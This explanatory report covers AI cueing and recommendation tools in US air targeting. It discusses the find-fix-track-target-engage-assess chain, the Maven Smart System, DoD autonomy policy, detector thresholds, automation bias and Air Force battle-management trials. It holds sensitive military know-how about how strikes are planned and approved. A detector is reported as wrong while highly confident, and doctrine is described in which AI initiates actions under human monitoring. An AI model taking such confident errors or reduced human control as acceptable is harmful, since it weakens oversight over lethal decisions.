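# AI Cues and Recommendations in Air Targeting: Shortening Analysis While Keeping Human Judgment

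## How air targeting works and where AI enters it

Air targeting is deciding what an air force will attack, with which weapon, when, and on whose authority. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes it as selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each, in light of the commander's objectives. Most of the work is analysis. People search images, compare reports, check maps and lists, and work out which aircraft can reach the target in time.

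In recent years the US military has brought artificial intelligence into this work. Some of the software points people to things they might have missed and some recommends what to do, but a person still decides. Supporters expect the software to take over the searching and sorting, leaving people more time to think. Critics expect people to decide sooner but approve whatever appears on the screen. Judging between these views requires knowing which parts of a targeting decision are search and which are judgment, and the two are fairly hard to separate.

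### Planned and dynamic targeting

The air tasking order, the plan for one day's flying, takes about 72 hours to build. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain why in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Staff routinely handle hundreds of targets per cycle. They match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, escorts, refueling tankers and radio frequencies. When the best match is unavailable, they have to rework the others. They have done much of this in spreadsheets and slides, which fall out of sync between headquarters. The Air Force calls this process deliberate targeting, also known as planned targeting.

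Dynamic targeting deals with objects that staff find, or that change, too late to include in the plan. It differs from planned targeting in the time available, which may be only minutes. The Air Force calls it a mistake to assume that planned targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for vehicles. Planners can put a truck on the tasking order if they know its usual movements, and a building can become an urgent target overnight.

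Commanders also hold back only a few aircraft for unexpected targets, so striking one often means leaving another target alone. The pressure extends beyond dynamic targeting. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two Georgetown researchers watched General Tommy Franks lose patience when a few dozen known targets rose in priority and he had to wait three or four days to hit them. There were too many to treat as unexpected targets, and their priority had changed too late for them to be included in the next day's plan.

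### One launcher, six steps

The Air Force divides dynamic targeting, informally called the kill chain, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the first four terms to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff; "engage" and "assess" were added later. Fogleman predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century the military would be able to locate, follow and aim at any moving object on Earth.

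A truck carrying a ballistic missile, for example, might hide under a road bridge, drive out at dusk, fire and hide again. Before anyone sees it, intelligence staff have marked the areas where such trucks are likely to appear and assigned sensors to watch those areas. One evening, a radar detects a moving vehicle in one of them, and an analyst has to decide whether it deserves a closer look. This is the find step, which yields only a candidate target.

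Fixing the target means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. That usually requires turning another sensor toward it, perhaps a drone that was filming something else. Staff in the air operations center, the headquarters that runs the air war, can often reassign the sensor themselves. Sometimes the decision goes up to the air component commander, the officer in charge of the campaign's air operations. The analysts then use video, radar and perhaps an intercepted radio signal to identify the vehicle, and everything later depends on that judgment. The Air Force asks whether the vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type it is and, where anyone can tell, what its crew intends. A launcher with its missile lowered can look much like a fuel tanker or a decoy. The analysts also estimate how long the vehicle will stay within reach.

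Sensor operators then track the truck while others work. If it enters a tunnel and a truck comes out at the far end, they can't assume it is the same one. The staff may have to fix or even find it again.

The target step can be the longest of the six. Targeteers, who specialize in analyzing targets, check the truck's position against the no-strike list and the locations of friendly troops. They estimate what a given weapon would do to people and buildings nearby. Operations staff look for an aircraft with the fuel, the munitions and a survivable route. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when troops may use force.

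Much of this work is lookup and arithmetic, but some of it requires judgment. In the Air Force's account, a target's military value depends on what the enemy could no longer do without it. Someone has to compare that value with the value of whatever the diverted aircraft would have struck. If a farmhouse stands eighty meters from the truck, someone also has to weigh the risk to a family who may be inside against the risk to the people the enemy's missile may hit. Waiting until the truck has left the village lowers the first risk and raises the second, so timing is part of the same judgment.

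A strike also needs approval from someone with the authority to give it. For urgent targets, the joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, can delegate this authority to the air component commander, who can delegate it to the director of the operations center or the chief of its combat operations division. The Air Force advises giving it to whoever has the best information and can talk directly to the weapon's operators. For certain sensitive targets, someone above the joint force commander holds the authority.

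In the engage step, an air battle manager on the ground or in a radar aircraft may pass the order to a crew. This officer directs aircraft and matches them to tasks during an operation. The staff or the crew confirm once more that the target is hostile. In the assess step, analysts study new images of the site to judge whether the strike destroyed the launcher. If it did not, they may recommend another strike.

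To finish within minutes, staff run in parallel steps that are sequential on paper, so targeteers may be choosing a weapon while analysts are still debating whether a truck is a launcher. A tool that speeds up one step can therefore put pressure on the people making a judgment in another.

### Cues, recommendations and the four kinds of automation

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens sorted automation into four kinds, according to the part of a person's task it takes over: gathering information, analyzing it, selecting an action, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each part to a different degree. Their scale for selecting an action starts with a machine that offers no help. At higher levels the machine lists every option, narrows the list, or suggests a single option. Near the top it acts unless a person vetoes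 the action in time, and at the very top it acts without regard to the person.

A *cue* belongs to the first two kinds. It is a machine signal that shows an operator where to look or what has changed, without proposing what to do about it. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps gave an example at an event covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Software went through the satellite imagery first, so the analyst checked the places it had marked instead of searching 700 square kilometers.

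A *recommendation*, which belongs to the third kind, is a machine output that proposes an action, such as a ranked choice of weapon for the launcher. It can also be a *course of action*, a sequence of actions with supporting aircraft and timing that would carry out the commander's intent. The Air Force has divided the third kind further into "decision functions" so that engineers can build a separate tool for each.

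| Step | What a machine can do about the launcher | Kind of automation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Scan radar and imagery; flag vehicles of the right shape | Gathering, analyzing | Cue |
| Fix | Compare several sensors; estimate type and position | Analyzing | Cue |
| Track | Steer a camera; alert the operator when the truck moves | Gathering, analyzing | Cue |
| Target | Estimate damage nearby; rank pairs of aircraft and weapon | Analyzing, selecting | Cue and recommendation |
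| Engage | Format and send the order once a person approves | Carrying out | An order |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after; propose a second strike | Analyzing, selecting | Cue and recommendation |

Tools do not always fit neatly into one row. In February 2026, Defense News reported a Lockheed Martin test in which an AI model aboard an F-35 fighter analyzed the aircraft's surroundings and showed the pilot potential targets. By the definitions above, this is a cue, because Defense News did not report that the model proposed an attack. But by marking an object as a potential target, the model also gives the pilot a tentative identification.

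At that point, analysts may show *automation bias*, which means accepting machine output, or missing what the machine missed, when other available evidence points elsewhere. For example, an analyst could pass along a "launcher" even though its hoses and tank are visible on the video, or overlook a real launcher in plain view because the software put no box around it.

Military writers have tried to define which judgments should stay with people. Defense News quotes Air Force doctrine of April 2025 as saying that AI "lacks context sensitivity and reasoning" and that military discretion lies with airmen. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, would let AI assist with checks on rules of engagement, military necessity and proportionality (whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain), but not replace the people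 who make them. He wants doctrine to specify when a person must intervene. He also backs a study that rejected certain machine-learning methods because they cannot explain their output. His reason is that a commander is legally responsible for the strike. This is a sound reason to want explanations, but an operator with ninety seconds might not read one.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American tool of this sort is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that fuses sensor and intelligence data and hosts AI tools for targeting. It draws on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use machine learning to find people and objects in intelligence imagery. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the platform in August 2020, and according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the test did not go especially well. The platform was central to the corps's targeting by 2022 and had 20,000 active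 users by 2025. By early 2026, every US combatant command held licenses.

Maven gives its users one shared picture built from imagery, reports and the positions of friendly units. Decision-support systems of this type can list likely threats and suggest which unit is best placed to engage each. Once a person approves, Maven sends the target data and the fire order straight to an artillery unit's system. Maven therefore uses all four kinds of automation, with human approval between the third and the fourth.

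Maven became famous because 20 people using it in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. That figure compares staffing in two very different settings and doesn't measure how many of the targets were right. It also comes from Army artillery and missile fire, which is simpler to plan than air strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no comparable tool that manages the whole air tasking cycle, and they say the main obstacle is data locked in individual units' files. Still, they cite press reports that Maven was a key enabler of the fast targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote while it was under way that AI tools can turn hours or even days of work into seconds, but that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

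### The US rule on human judgment

To support that assurance, people usually cite the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Semi-autonomous weapons correspond roughly to what academics call "human in the loop," according to Just Security. The directive also requires rigorous testing and training, and the Department's summary adds that people who authorize or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive bans no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) noted. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had kept the central phrase from the 2012 version without resolving its ambiguity.

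On a plain reading, the directive does not cover software that scans imagery, ranks aircraft and shows the result to a person, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems." The AI model in the F-35 is a harder case because it is inside an armed aircraft. Even where the directive does apply, its central standard is that the weapon's design must *allow* judgment. It sets no minimum time for review and does not require an operator to look at the underlying video before accepting a label. An officer who approves a list in seconds may therefore be using a compliant system, but is still bound by the law of war and the rules of engagement.

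The rule may already have changed. In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No published update has come to light, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The memorandum covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt, including decision support as well as weapons, and calls for that AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also orders new testing methods and holds commanders accountable, but it does not specify how carefully an operator must review a recommendation.

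NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg News report from June 2026, also describes a revision to targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. A new chapter covers future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," in which a person's role would be to stop an action rather than start it. The revision also warns against over-relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

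In 2021 the Pentagon issued six "responsible AI" tenets, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. They were set out in a memo, which doesn't have the force of a department instruction. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. As of February, the office that helps teach the tenets had filled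 three of its ten authorized posts.

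## The case for cues that tell operators where to look

Modern sensors collect far more imagery than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this figure and adds that military drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar does. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls that people spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it.

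Cueing tools take over the search and leave the interpretation to people. Without them, much of the imagery would go unexamined. Pierson (2026) makes the strongest recent case for these tools in *Sensing the Threat*. She is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces US imagery intelligence. She proposes that software routinely make the first pass over imagery and that analysts have to justify searching by hand. Analysts would spend their time on what the activity means and what could follow from acting on it.

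Pierson compares this with radiology, where a large randomized trial in Sweden assigned women in a breast-screening program to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. In an early analysis of 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. The AI-supported group also had 12 percent fewer cancers that surfaced between screenings, a rough measure of what the readers had missed, though that difference could be due to chance.

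Breast screening is an easier case than a battlefield, because clinics take much the same picture every day and there are no decoys. But the trial shows that machine flags can help experts find more without overwhelming them with false alarms. It also checked for misses, which reports on military tests rarely include.

### 44, 85 and 95 percent

The clearest military figures come from Colonel O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the XVIII Airborne Corps. At an online event on October 28, 2021, which Air & Space Forces Magazine covered, he described a "recent test" in which algorithms narrowed down the data and analysts vetted what was left. AI alone scored 44 percent and people alone about 85 percent. People given AI cues showing where to look scored over 95 percent, and they finished in about an hour work that had previously taken more than 320 minutes.

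Software that does worse than people can still improve their work if it makes different mistakes. A detector covers every square kilometer at the same pace but may confuse a launcher with a fuel tanker. An analyst can usually tell them apart once she is looking at them, but her attention may fade after four hours of empty desert.

It is unclear, however, what the percentages measure. The magazine calls the first two "precision," which normally means the share of flagged objects that are real targets. O'Callaghan spoke more loosely of "our capabilities to identify what to look for." If the AI's 44 percent was the share of real targets it found, analysts who checked only its cues could not have found more than 44 percent, so they must also have searched elsewhere. If it was precision, the analysts did well at rejecting false cues, but the figures don't show how many targets went undetected.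 Precision fits the magazine's wording better, but it would be the weaker result.

Nobody appears to have published a report of the test. O'Callaghan did not give its date, the number of analysts or images, or the kinds of target. He also did not say whether the same people worked with and without the AI, which matters because people do better on images they have seen before.

His remarks recapped Scarlet Dragon, the corps's exercise series, but the magazine does not link the test to a particular exercise. According to Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021), that month's exercise used satellite images, with thousands of potential targets spread over some 7,200 square kilometers of ranges from Virginia to Georgia. The article also quotes O'Callaghan on a preliminary trial "last August" that surpassed his team's expectations. If he meant August 2020, his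 description is more favorable than the account of that first trial in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

A laboratory result is consistent with his figures. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) tested volunteers on a simulated drone task in virtual reality under a high workload. When the AI's cue was correct, pairs of people reached the right answer 91.7 percent of the time, and groups of eight, deciding by majority, did so 99 percent of the time. These figures cover only the favorable trials, and the results differ when the cue is wrong.

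### What a threshold costs the operator

A detector scores each object, and engineers choose the score at which an object becomes a cue. That choice determines how many targets the operator never sees and how much time she spends on things that aren't targets.

Suppose a radar and several cameras pick up 10,000 objects in one evening, including cars, tractors, sheds and fuel trucks. Twenty of the objects are missile launchers. The table compares two settings of the same detector, assuming an operator needs 30 seconds to check each cue.

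| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged (hit rate) | 90% | 70% |
| Other objects flagged (false-alarm rate) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Total cues | About 118 | About 24 |
| Real launchers among them | 18 | 14 |
| Launchers missed | 2 | 6 |
| Time to check every cue | 59 minutes | 12 minutes |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about 100 false cues, because 9,980 of the objects are harmless. Only 18 cues are real, so the operator rejects five or six for every launcher she finds. With the stricter threshold, more than half her cues are real, but four more launchers go undetected.

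On time alone, the looser setting seems worthwhile, since it takes an extra 47 minutes and finds four more launchers, or about 12 minutes for each. Checking the 9,882 objects it leaves unflagged would take about 82 hours at 30 seconds apiece, and they contain two launchers. No air operations center has 82 hours for that, so nobody checks them. The operator sees every false alarm and gets a fair idea of how often they occur, but she doesn't see the misses and may go on thinking there are none.

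Operators also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who review alerts about attacks on computer networks and recognize 90 percent of the real attacks they review. When they review only a small share of the alerts, the system detects 97.1 percent of attacks and acts on 12.6 percent of harmless events. When they review all of them, the system acts on only 0.7 percent of harmless events, but it detects only 88.5 percent of attacks because the analysts dismiss some real ones.

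The model's numbers imply that its reviewers let through about one false alarm in twenty. If the operator in the launcher example did equally well, the looser setting would leave her with about 16 correctly confirmed launchers and five harmless vehicles wrongly confirmed as launchers. The stricter setting would leave about 13 launchers and perhaps one harmless vehicle, or none. So the 47 minutes may not be the looser setting's only drawback. Later checks might catch the five vehicles, but the people making those checks would start from an analyst's confirmation.

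The rate of one in twenty probably wouldn't apply at both settings, since the false alarms that pass a strict threshold are likely to be the ones that look most like launchers. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports a related effect in identity checks, where people's ability to catch false matches depended on the algorithm and its security setting.

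Some experimental evidence favors the looser setting. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional annotators mark every face in videos so that software could blur them. One group worked without AI. A second had a "restrained" AI that marked only faces it scored highly, and a third had a "zealous" AI that marked doubtful ones too. Over 3,466 hours, the zealous AI did more to cut the time and raise the share of faces found, because deleting a false box took two clicks, while drawing a missing one could mean adjusting it frame by frame. When the researchers later took the AI away, they found that working with the restrained version had harmed people's skills.

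But those annotators had to check every frame anyway, so they could catch what the AI missed. A false box also did no harm beyond the two clicks. In targeting, a loose threshold makes the most sense at the find step, where another sensor takes a closer look next. It is much harder to defend for a label that goes straight to the person choosing a weapon.

### When a cue arrives

A correct cue helps only if it arrives while someone can still act on it. Suppose a launcher will stay in the open for 20 minutes. The nearest armed aircraft is 12 minutes away, and the staff need at least five minutes to identify the launcher, check for civilians and get approval. If they won't send the aircraft until they have approval, the cue has to reach them within the first three minutes. A later cue can help them track the launcher or prepare for its next appearance, but it can't lead to a strike this time.

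Much of the delay occurs before any analyst is involved. Colonel Molly Solsbury, then the XVIII Airborne Corps's chief data officer, told reporters in 2021 that sensing tended to be the slowest part of the kill chain. That October, the corps tested sending commercial satellite images directly to Army terminals, as described in Breaking Defense's *Army, NRO Pioneer Direct Sat Imagery Downlink In 'Scarlet Dragon'*. Pierson would also run the detector on the satellite, which could then send down a small detection before the full image.

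The delays have shrunk, at least in exercises. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in the first Scarlet Dragon, in late 2020, the corps needed 743 minutes to find one inflatable tank and pass the target digitally to a Marine missile unit. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that by May 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, was citing a targeting cell that had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes, though he gave no exact times. Rising demand can bring delays back. In August 2024 Whitworth said that Maven had begun to slow because its users had multiplied while its computing power had stayed at the 2017 level, although ExecutiveGov reports that he later said the agency was keeping up.

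An alert can reach an operator two seconds after the software produces it and still be based on an image from an hour ago. In that hour, a truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could have reached any point in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometers, if the roads allowed it. The operator needs to see when the sensor took the image, because the time of the alert can make old information look new.

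Whether an alert should interrupt the operator also depends on what she is doing when it appears. If she is working out whether a blast would reach a farmhouse, an alert about a new possible launcher can often wait a minute in a queue, but a report that people have just walked into the farmhouse can't. If both alerts have the same sound and color, she has to stop and read each one to find out whether it is urgent.

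Grouping alerts helps with this. Two sensors that each pass over a launcher four times can produce eight alerts about one truck, and a single entry showing all eight sightings is easier to deal with. In their pilot studies, Xu and colleagues saw annotators spend most of their effort on a small fraction of the AI's suggestions, including tiny boxes, brief tracks and clusters of duplicates. They also tried labeling detections "certain" or "uncertain," but dropped the labels because they confused people. Grouping also carries a risk, because software may merge two launchers parked side by side into one entry, and staff may stop looking once they have dealt with it.

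Some cues can arrive earlier because they don't depend on recognizing the object. Whitworth told Defense One (2025) that Maven's next stage could detect anomalies, such as a truck where nobody expected one or a weapons plant that has suddenly become busy. These cues also leave more of the interpretation to people. An alert that something new is parked at a site gives an analyst less of a conclusion to accept than a box labeled "launcher." Pierson similarly says that the advantage of Chinese monitoring of the South China Sea lies in constantly detecting change and doesn't require classifying every vessel perfectly. But detecting change produces a different kind of false alarm, since most changes in a landscape are harvests, roadworks and people going about their business.

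*Raven Sentry*, a participant's account, describes a tool of the same name that US forces in Afghanistan used from late 2020 to try to predict attacks on district and provincial centers. The American withdrawal in 2021 cut the experiment short.

### Cues that warn against a strike

A cue can also show an operator a reason not to attack. This kind of cue stays useful longer than a cue about a new target, because staff can act on it until the crew releases the weapon.

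Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration by Palantir, the company that builds the Maven Smart System. One of its tools, the Collateral Concern Check Framework, searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian sites. The tool always searches the no-strike list, and commanders choose the other data sources, the size of the circle and how many times staff must run the check before a strike.

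The no-strike list can be out of date, and much of what people know about civilians is in aid agencies' PDFs, news reports, videos and social media posts rather than in any list. A targeteer who has only minutes can't read all of that. Palantir therefore offers AI tools that scan these sources for signs of civilians, as part of an application the Air Force uses. The user confirms or rejects each finding, and the later checks can include the confirmed ones.

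The no-strike list would probably not mention the farmhouse near the launcher, but an aid worker's report from last week might say that three displaced families had moved in. Software can find that passage among thousands of pages, and the targeteer can then consider whether it describes the same house and whether the families are likely still there.

Missing civilians is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check, or perhaps loses the target, while a miss may lead to deaths. This is a reason to set a low threshold for warnings, though not so low that operators start dismissing them out of habit. Staff also need to understand that an empty result means only that the chosen sources contained no sign of civilians within the chosen distance. If the commander has set the radius at 50 meters, a house 80 meters away won't appear, and a family that has never come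 to an aid agency's notice or posted a video won't appear at any setting.

Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, welcomes these tools but doubts that they would matter in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day, many of them military sites far from civilians. But the 2026 Iran campaign suggests that the tools could matter even when there are many targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, and investigators considered them likely responsible for striking a school. A note identifying the building as a school was missed. Some targeting experts now want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for a person to review. A mismatch would not have settled whether to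 strike, but it would have given someone a reason to check the target.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit, also thinks AI could help reduce civilian deaths, but she worries about the pace. Militaries mostly buy these tools to save time, yet staff need time to understand who lives near a target and to investigate a warning before it can do much good.

Even with a perfect warning, an operator still has a decision to make. In 2010, Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town when fighters in its buildings opened fire on an American convoy. The law of war and his rules of engagement allowed him to bomb them, but he already knew civilians were nearby. He and his wingman had to judge whether the convoy could hold out without the bombs. They saw that the fire was not destroying vehicles or killing anyone, so they waited,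 and a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later.

### The detector that was wrong and highly confident

These benefits depend on the detector working in the field roughly as it did when engineers set its threshold. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 Defense One article, recounts a test, described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, in which one did not. Engineers first used an experimental target recognizer to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. They then used it to find several missiles in data from a sensor almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time," although its confidence was 90 percent.

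Simpson blamed the training data. Researchers call an algorithm brittle when it fails outside the narrow conditions it learned from. Brittleness is hard to avoid in military work because engineers can collect many pictures of pedestrians but few of an enemy's missiles, and those few may all come from one angle. Military Times was still citing the case in 2026, but the only public evidence for it is one general's spoken account. He did not name the program, give the number of images or define "accurate."

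Supporters of cueing can reply that the failure shows why a person should check the machine's output. That is a good answer to false alarms, but experiments are needed to show how often people catch them. A confidence score of 90 percent beside a wrong label won't help people notice the error.

It is a poor remedy for missed targets. Suppose a new sensor angle cut the hit rate in the launcher example from 90 to 25 percent without changing the false-alarm rate. The operator would get about 105 cues instead of 118, and only five of them would be launchers, down from 18. She would see only a slight drop in the number of cues. The other 15 launchers would be among the objects nobody checks.

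*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps recalled seeing an algorithm get worse as the weather changed. They were working with its developers in 90-day cycles of testing and revision, so they could get it improved quickly. An operator in another unit who sees the same problem months after delivery may not know whom to call.

Evidence on newer detectors is patchy. A summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, puts Maven at about 60 percent and human analysts at 84 percent. If the tasks were comparable, which is far from certain, the software had improved since O'Callaghan's test but was still well behind people. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims better performance, listing among Maven's successes models improved "to meet or exceed human detection, classification,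 and tracking performance." MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also begun an accreditation program with common criteria for the accuracy and reliability of imagery models.

Pierson thinks the technology is mature, but she wants developers to validate targeting models across sensors, conditions and time, and to keep retraining them as enemies change their equipment and camouflage. She notes that telling a tank from a truck is often enough for general analysis, but targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90.

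The Army is now trying to build detectors that cope with this variety. In autumn 2026 it announced that it had tested its aided target recognition software with an operational unit, using models trained on targets in a range of environments to spot hidden or camouflaged vehicles. A live flight test in Arizona is planned. ExecutiveGov's report of the announcement includes no accuracy figures, either for familiar conditions or for the kind of change in sensor or angle that made the 2021 program fail.

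## The case for machines that generate and rank options

The most laborious part of targeting comes after the cue. Once an analyst has confirmed the launcher, someone has to find an aircraft within reach, a suitable weapon, a tanker, a sensor to keep watch and a data link to connect them, all available at the same time. Captain Steven Mohan, an air battle manager, called this "a very slow process" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

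Suppose an officer can choose from six strike aircraft, three kinds of weapon, four jamming aircraft, five tankers and three sensors. Picking one of each gives 1,080 combinations for a single target, many of which will fail on fuel, timing or distance. Three targets at once give more than a billion, before she rules out those that use the same aircraft twice. Officers try combinations they have used before and take one that works, rather than going through them all.

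Habit may also keep her from considering better options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, another battle manager, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. For people who want machines to propose actions, the chance to find such alternatives is as strong an argument as speed.

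An Army trial gives this case some support. In May 2025 the 41st Field Artillery Brigade had a large language model called CAMOGPT draft targeting plans alongside its human planners. *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*, by Maxwell, Roger and Davis, reports that the model produced workable plans in under five minutes and exposed gaps in sensor coverage and flaws in the order of fire that a hurried staff might have missed. But it could not analyze terrain, did poorly with badly structured inputs and lacked the judgment to interpret the commander's intent. Colonel Maxwell commands the brigade, and the article gives no count of plans or errors, so it is better evidence that such a tool can be useful than of how often its plans are right.

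### Taking battle management apart

The Air Force bases its plan for such tools on its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which breaks command and control into separate decisions. Colonel Jonathan Zall led the work in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model has 52 subfunctions in four areas: battle command, planning, analysis and management. Thirteen of them are in battle management. Each subfunction describes one decision a person makes and the information it requires.

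Zall's team began with a complaint that companies were showing the Air Force sophisticated software based on flawed or outdated ideas of how battle management works. Officials feared the software would help commanders make bad decisions sooner. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management to underpin requirements*, Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia, who headed the team, called battle management a "black box." Analysts who watched headquarters at work could describe what the staff did but not whether they did it well. The team therefore tried to write down the decisions any battle manager must make, whatever the headquarters or software.

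A written list of decisions also makes tools testable. In its *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024), the Department of the Air Force asked companies to comment on a draft meant to define each function's boundaries and set quantitative measures of performance within a common scenario. Two systems that do the same job could then be compared on the same test.

Zall describes this as adding science to what officers had long called an art. He concedes in Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* that there is no "mathematical solution for war," but says the model helps separate the tasks that suit machines from those that need people. This is harder than the list makes it look, because a single function can include both kinds of task.

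### The three functions the Air Force has tested

The Air Force tested three of the functions in 2025, one per trial, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In May 2026 it ran all three together. In Air Force terms, an "effect" is the change a commander wants, and an "effector" is whatever can bring it about, such as an aircraft, a ship or a jammer.

| Decision function | Input | Output | What the person chooses |
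|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive actionable entity | An object of interest, with the rules of engagement and the time available | Possible actions toward it | Whether to act, and to what end |
| Match effectors | A list of possible effects | For each effect, a ranking of the capabilities, or sets of capabilities, that suit it best | Which match to use, given what else those forces could be doing |
| Generate battle courses of action | Ranked pairs of effects and effectors | For each pair, the support it needs from start to finish | Which plan to carry out, and when to commit |

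*Perceive actionable entity* establishes which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable," according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force account. For the launcher, the output might be to destroy it, disrupt its communications or keep following it. Software can use distances and inventories to calculate whether an action is possible. To help determine whether it is permissible, engineers can write some of the rules of engagement into code, but whether a truck's crew has hostile intent is still a matter of interpretation. Whether an action is desirable depends on what the commander wants to achieve and what he is willing to risk for it.

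Descriptions of this function also differ on where it starts. The official account covers rescue and resupply as well as attack, and begins with an object to act on. DefenseScoop describes the function as deciding whether an object should become a target. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the model, said the 2026 tools identified and categorized "potential entities." If the tool also identifies objects, its list of actions depends on whether it classified the truck as a launcher, and the person reviewing the list needs to check that classification first.

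The Department of Defense describes *match effectors* as finding the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. This function automates the combining that Mohan found slow. In the 2025 trial, the options included Army missile-defense batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities, and the software often included reasons with its ranking.

A ranking puts several considerations on one scale. Suppose one aircraft can reach the launcher in 6 minutes with a large bomb, and another in 15 minutes with a smaller one that is less likely to damage the farmhouse. Which ranks first depends on how many minutes of delay a given reduction in risk to the family is worth. Ohlund says the tools ranked their options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Someone therefore had to turn that intent into something software could use, and in doing so made part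 of the decision before any launcher appeared.

*Generate battle courses of action* builds a plan around each match. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs different help, such as refueling, reconnaissance, cyber support or suppression of air defenses. The software can work out many of these plans at once, so the officer has others ready if one fails. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the trial as a skeptic, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The officer still has to work out what is missing from them.

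### Small services and the orchestrator

The Air Force wants a separate microservice, a small program that does one job, for each subfunction. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a company can understand a single function's requirements and design a tool for it within a week. Before the 2025 trial of match effectors, developers watched crews work without machine help, and it is easier to learn from watching crews when the task is narrow.

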